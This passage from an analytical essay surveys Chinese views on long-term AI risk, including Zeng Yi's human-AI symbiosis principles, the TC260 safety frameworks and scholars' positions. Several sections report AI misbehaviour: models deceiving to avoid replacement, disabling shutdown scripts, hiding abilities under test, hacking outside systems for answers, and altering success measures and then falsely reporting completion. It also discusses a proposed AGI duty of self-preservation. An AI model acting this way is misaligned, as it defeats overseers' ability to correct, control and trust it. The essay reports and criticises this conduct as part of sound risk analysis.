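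Zeng and colleagues recognise that a self would also bring dangers. They expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for dignity, privacy and a right to exist, and a machine that wants to exist has a reason to resist being switched off. They concede that theory of mind can help a machine deceive people as well as understand them. They propose combining empathy with oversight and starting early. But this depends on early lessons lasting, and Zeng's own slides list the possibility that AI that redesigns itself will "change its goal".

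### What would a superintelligence need from people?

In nature, mutually beneficial symbiosis usually lasts because each side needs the other. A fig tree needs a wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp needs the fig to breed in. But a superintelligence that could run its own power stations and build its own computers might need nothing from humans.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical study from November, models this problem by treating AI systems and humans as populations under natural selection. In the model, humans have some protection while AI depends on them. Once AI can grow without human help, alignment can erode and even disappear, and the human population may die out. Alignment that people establish through control also fades after the control ends, unless human reciprocation keeps favouring aligned systems. This supports Zeng's view that how humans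 treat AI matters. It counts against his hope that early training will last, although a model of populations cannot show what one well-designed superintelligence would do.

Parents look after infants who can do nothing for them, so care does not always depend on need. Zeng and colleagues trace human morality to mammals' care for their young. But evolution produced that care because infants carry their parents' genes, and a superintelligence would have no such tie to humans. As a substitute, *Eigenism* (2026) proposes that each AI system share so much history with a particular person that protecting the person would be a form of self-protection. That might make an AI loyal to its owner, even if the owner were a dictator, but it would do little for everyone else.

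Zeng and colleagues write that there would be "no guarantee" that AGI and superintelligence would live in harmony with humans, though shared values would give these systems "good reasons" to do so. Failure by either side would mean failure overall, so symbiosis could fail even if people fulfilled all their duties under the Principles on Symbiosis.

### Better to slow down

By 2026 Zeng was giving more weight to that possibility. In February, China Daily published English excerpts from an interview he gave to People's Daily, under the title *Superintelligence development* (2026). He hoped that superintelligence would be "super-altruistic", but asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent". Three years earlier he had thought superior altruism likely.

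He also described AGI as an "information processing tool" and compared only superintelligence to life. In 2023 he had described both as alive. The change may be smaller than it looks, because in the Chinese original, People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), he was defining what people "now" call AGI. He may still believe that a more advanced kind of AGI would be alive. But if AGI is only a tool, humans have no duty to preserve it, and the rule against threatening its survival as a group no longer has a basis.

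In a passage of the Chinese text that the English excerpts omit, Zeng cited research in which leading language models used deception to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and hid misconduct when they realised they were being tested. He found this alarming. Yet the Principles on Symbiosis had made self-preservation a duty of AGI, within limits, and he did not explain how people should tell when it is acceptable.

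Zeng told the interviewer that self-awareness would make superintelligence harder to control. But because self-awareness might develop anyway, he said it would be safer for superintelligence to form its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This argument is more modest than the one from Descartes because it only requires people to prepare for a machine that has a self, not to give it one.

In the meantime, he wanted caution. He thought safety should be part of a model's "genes", and that developers should not weaken safeguards to make a model more capable. He called for an international institution able to coordinate AI governance, and said that countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. In his view, it was better to "slow down a bit" than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. The 2019 Long-term Planning provision had recommended only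 encouraging research and considering strategic designs. Zeng now wanted developers to slow down, though he still did not specify by how much or under what conditions they could speed up again.

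## How do the provisions compare with other Chinese accounts of long-term AI risk?

Two later government texts kept the aim of the Long-term Planning provision but dropped its references to AGI and superintelligence. Chinese officials have since put more weight on another aim, keeping AI under human control. Chinese scholars discuss superintelligence more openly, though they disagree about what makes it dangerous.

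### What the government texts kept

The National Governance Principles came out three weeks after the Beijing text, and the last principle ends with a sentence much like the Long-term Planning provision. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates it as a call to research and anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to ensure that AI "always moves in a direction that is beneficial to society".

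The phrase "increasingly advanced AI" covers an improved translation app as well as a superintelligence, so a ministry could follow the sentence without studying superintelligence. The committee also left "nature" out of the sentence, but this matters less because another of the eight principles calls for environmental friendliness. The national text is firmer in one respect, because it calls on "various parties related to AI development" to "ensure" a good outcome, whereas the Beijing AI Principles ask only that strategic designs be considered.

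The national committee was also clearer about harmony. Its first principle explicitly calls for "human-machine harmony", an idea the Beijing AI Principles leave readers to infer. A separate principle covers cooperation between disciplines, regions and countries.

China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It uses "always" (始终) twice, once about benefit and once about control.

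| Text | Systems it refers to | What AI should "always" do |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Benefit society and nature |
| National Governance Principles, June 2019 | "Increasingly advanced AI" | Move in a direction that benefits society |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI in general | Develop in a direction that benefits human civilisation; stay under human control |

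Zeng led the Beijing drafting and sat on the national committee, so he may have carried the sentence from one text to the other. But the committee had probably begun its draft before the Beijing text came out. Either group could have borrowed the sentence from the other, or both could have used a stock phrase of Chinese policy.

The evidence that the 2023 Initiative drew on the National Governance Principles is much stronger. Both warn of bias in data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product development and application, in that order. Both also call for AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, in the same order. The ministry's drafters almost certainly consulted the 2019 national text. The Long-term Planning provision shares nothing this specific with the Initiative.

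### Loss of control

The Initiative makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control, whereas the Long-term Planning provision gave nobody that task. A few months before the Initiative, at the Security Council debate that Zeng also addressed, China's ambassador Zhang Jun called for humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, includes the quotation. The memo collects statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so it is a poor guide to how often officials talk this way.

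More detail came from the standards committee TC260, which has published a new AI safety framework every September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), the 2024 version already included, as an extreme scenario, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. China Daily reported that in the 2025 version, Framework 2.0, the committee wrote that self-awareness could not be ruled out and that systems might try to break free. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that this version also covered catastrophic risks in more depth.

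The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats some of the danger as already present. In the preface, the committee says AI already shows signs of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human control. It also cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke into outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these fits a case in Zhang's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a task.

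These risks are much more specific than the "potential risks" of 2019. None of them requires a machine to be self-aware, so the committee no longer needs that speculative idea to explain how people might lose control. The framework also calls for prompt action against threats to human survival and for research on agreed rules for catastrophic risks. But it makes innovation the "first priority", and a developer could also cite that line to justify releasing a doubtful model.

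Like the Beijing AI Principles, the framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can measure a company against. But it has more official backing than the Beijing text had, because TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the national internet regulator, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

Two months earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). The framework's principle on loss of control repeats a long passage of the speech word for word, so the agreement between them is a sign of the official line rather than of independent conclusions.

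Xi's meaning is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. She thinks he probably meant systems that misbehave. But she points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she doubts that the speech proves a concern with alignment. A chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would be out of control in the political sense, even if it did what its user asked.

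The speech gives little support to a symbiosis of humans and machines. Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", but answered that AI should be a "trusted tool". In Zeng's scheme of tool, partner and enemy, the tool relationship is the one without harmony. The Chinese text does contain 和衷共济, the idiom Zeng traced harmony to in 2020, but Xi applied it to countries cooperating on governance, and the official English translation is "solidarity". This use is close to the institutional reading of the Harmony and Cooperation provision.

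During the conference, governments also signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. That provision seemed to call for this kind of institution, although the organization's stated purpose is more to help developing countries catch up in AI than to prevent a race.

### A Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. In English, "general" comes next to "intelligence", which suggests a mind as broad as a person's. In Chinese, 通用, an everyday word for things with many uses, comes before the whole expression for "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that is good at many tasks but not necessarily at a human level. According to a translator's note to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese writers usually use the term in this second sense.

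The term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so a city that promises money for it may be joining a race to build a machine as capable as a human being, or may only be funding better office chatbots. Safety rules that use the term are ambiguous in the same way, because they might apply to products already on sale or to machines that nobody has built.

The translator's rule does not work everywhere. Yuan's article is about the AI scientist Zhu Songchun, who says 通用人工智能 must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions from its own values. A versatile chatbot would fall far short of this, so "general-purpose" is too weak a translation here.

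The Beijing provision avoids the difficulty, at least in English, because it lists "AGI" alongside superintelligence. The term "strong AI" (强人工智能) does not resolve the difficulty in other texts, because some writers use it for AGI alone, while Zeng has used it for both AGI and superintelligence.

### What kind of problem is it?

Huang Tiejun, who was BAAI's dean when it released the Beijing AI Principles, later co-wrote a much fuller account of the risks. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats these risks as an engineering problem and identifies three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with their own consciousness, which may be uncontrollable.

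Liu and colleagues propose to assess a system's capability, motivation and behaviour. Assessing behaviour alone is not enough, because an AGI might obey people while it is weak and stop once it is strong, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Early tests would then be a poor guide to how it would act later. They therefore want developers to choose the system's motives in advance, give it human values and add explicit rules that block harmful actions.

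This is the kind of research the Long-term Planning provision called for, and it gives engineers something to work on. But the remedy is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues want AGI to "learn to learn", but also to serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative, and a machine probably could not do both. Zeng later proposed giving AI a sense of self, which is nearly the opposite of making it a passive servant.

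Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. In a People's Daily interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), he divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and damage to society as a whole, and said loss of control worried him most. He accepted the word "partnership" for relations between humans and AI, with neither side the master of the other. But he wanted humans to keep "ultimate control" and never delegate value judgements to AI.

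The interviewer noticed the difficulty and suggested that a partner would have to be an agent in its own right. Xue admitted that this was likely to be contentious. Partnership and control can go together, as when a junior partner in a law firm has real responsibilities while the senior partners keep a veto. But that relationship is much less equal than "neither is the master" suggests.

Xue said AI development should not reach the stage where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. The Beijing drafters had not named any such limit. When asked whether a pause could work, however, he described the danger again without explaining how anyone would stop it. He also said that China's technical strength gives it a duty to lead on governance. He was speaking to the Communist Party's own newspaper, where praise for China's role is expected, so his willingness to raise the question of a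 pause is more informative than that claim.

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) criticize most accounts for treating superintelligence as a stronger version of today's AI. In a report for a forum at the same conference where Xi spoke, they reject three common assumptions: that AI develops continuously from narrow systems to superintelligence, that its risks can be sorted into levels, and that it is a tool. They believe that superintelligence would change how human beings exist, not just add new risks. Xi's "trusted tool" and TC260's grading of risks both rest on assumptions that Yang and colleagues reject.

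They call the new danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as taking place in shared spaces, or spheres, as small as a couple or as large as a nation. On this view, an AI forms a sphere with its user and gradually changes what the user believes and wants, so it is not an outside hazard like a flood. Someone whose judgement has changed in this way can't easily step back and assess the risk.

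Their main example is an American who killed himself after becoming attached to Google's chatbot Gemini, and whose father sued the company. The case supports their point about relationships but counts against the claim of a break with present-day AI, because Gemini was not a superintelligence. If an ordinary chatbot can already draw someone into such a sphere, the danger has grown continuously out of today's systems.

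Yang and colleagues want humans and AI to live under contracts. Software would monitor for ethical conflicts, suspend the action and leave the decision to people. Like Zeng, they hope to move from one-sided to mutual alignment in a society of human-machine symbiosis. They also observe that a state that grows strong may abandon a contract it made when it was weak. A superintelligence might do the same, and no court could make it pay damages.

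Other Chinese researchers doubt that such machines are coming. In China Daily's *Openness and cooperation key for AI development* (2025), Qi Guojun of Westlake University says there is not enough evidence that AI will become self-aware and that the idea is largely science fiction. He compares AI's problems with the piracy and harmful content that came with the internet. Even if he is right about self-awareness, a system could escape control without it.

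Ma Xingjun, a Fudan researcher, also regards AI as a tool and thinks talk of doomsday is exaggerated. Yet according to Zhang, Ma found in his own work on self-improving AI that systems sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported that they had finished. Ma wants safety to advance as fast as capability. His position is probably the easiest to defend, because it requires no view on whether machines can be conscious.

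### A survey from before ChatGPT

In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, published in 2023, Zeng and Sun surveyed people in China about whether they wanted strong AI at all, defining it as AGI and superintelligence together. They received 1,032 valid responses to 13 questions between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 per cent were from other natural sciences, 5 per cent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations.

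About 77 per cent of respondents thought that people should develop strong AI, and 68 per cent thought it would pose a risk to human existence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both views. Written answers suggest that many respondents supported development despite the risk because they expected large gains in productivity and convenience.

Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64 per cent, but only about 55 of them took part. Among the 63 respondents with academic honours, 79 per cent were in favour and 72 per cent saw a risk to human existence, a level of worry similar to that of other respondents.

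About 69 per cent thought strong AI could live in harmony with humans, and nearly the same share thought humans were willing to live in harmony with it. The questions used Zeng's vocabulary of harmonious coexistence, which may have encouraged agreement. Fewer respondents might have agreed if asked whether people would accept a machine as a colleague with legal rights.

The sample is not representative of China. The researchers published the questionnaire online and shared it through their contacts on WeChat, a messaging app, so people already interested in AI were more likely to see it. The dates are also of limited use because one of the options, "after 2120", has no end. Zeng and Sun report that 89 per cent chose that option or an earlier date, and they compare this with a foreign survey in which 90 per cent expected such AI by about 2109. The 89 per cent could include people who expect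 it centuries later.

### New institutions

Zeng later founded two research bodies in this field: the Center for Long-term AI, whose researchers worked on the survey, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Both fit the Long-term Planning provision, but Zeng, a lead drafter, might well have founded them without it, given his interests.

The national body is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates its launch to February 2025, while MIRI gives June. Carnegie's date is more likely to be right because it comes from a detailed study of the organisation. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The example of those institutes explains its creation better than a sentence in the 2019 Beijing principles does. Its Chinese name means "research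 network for AI development and safety", which puts development before safety, unlike the English name.

CnAISDA's leaders include Zeng, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the dangers of AI. Xue complained that international agreements on AI were "fragmented", and Zeng said there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.
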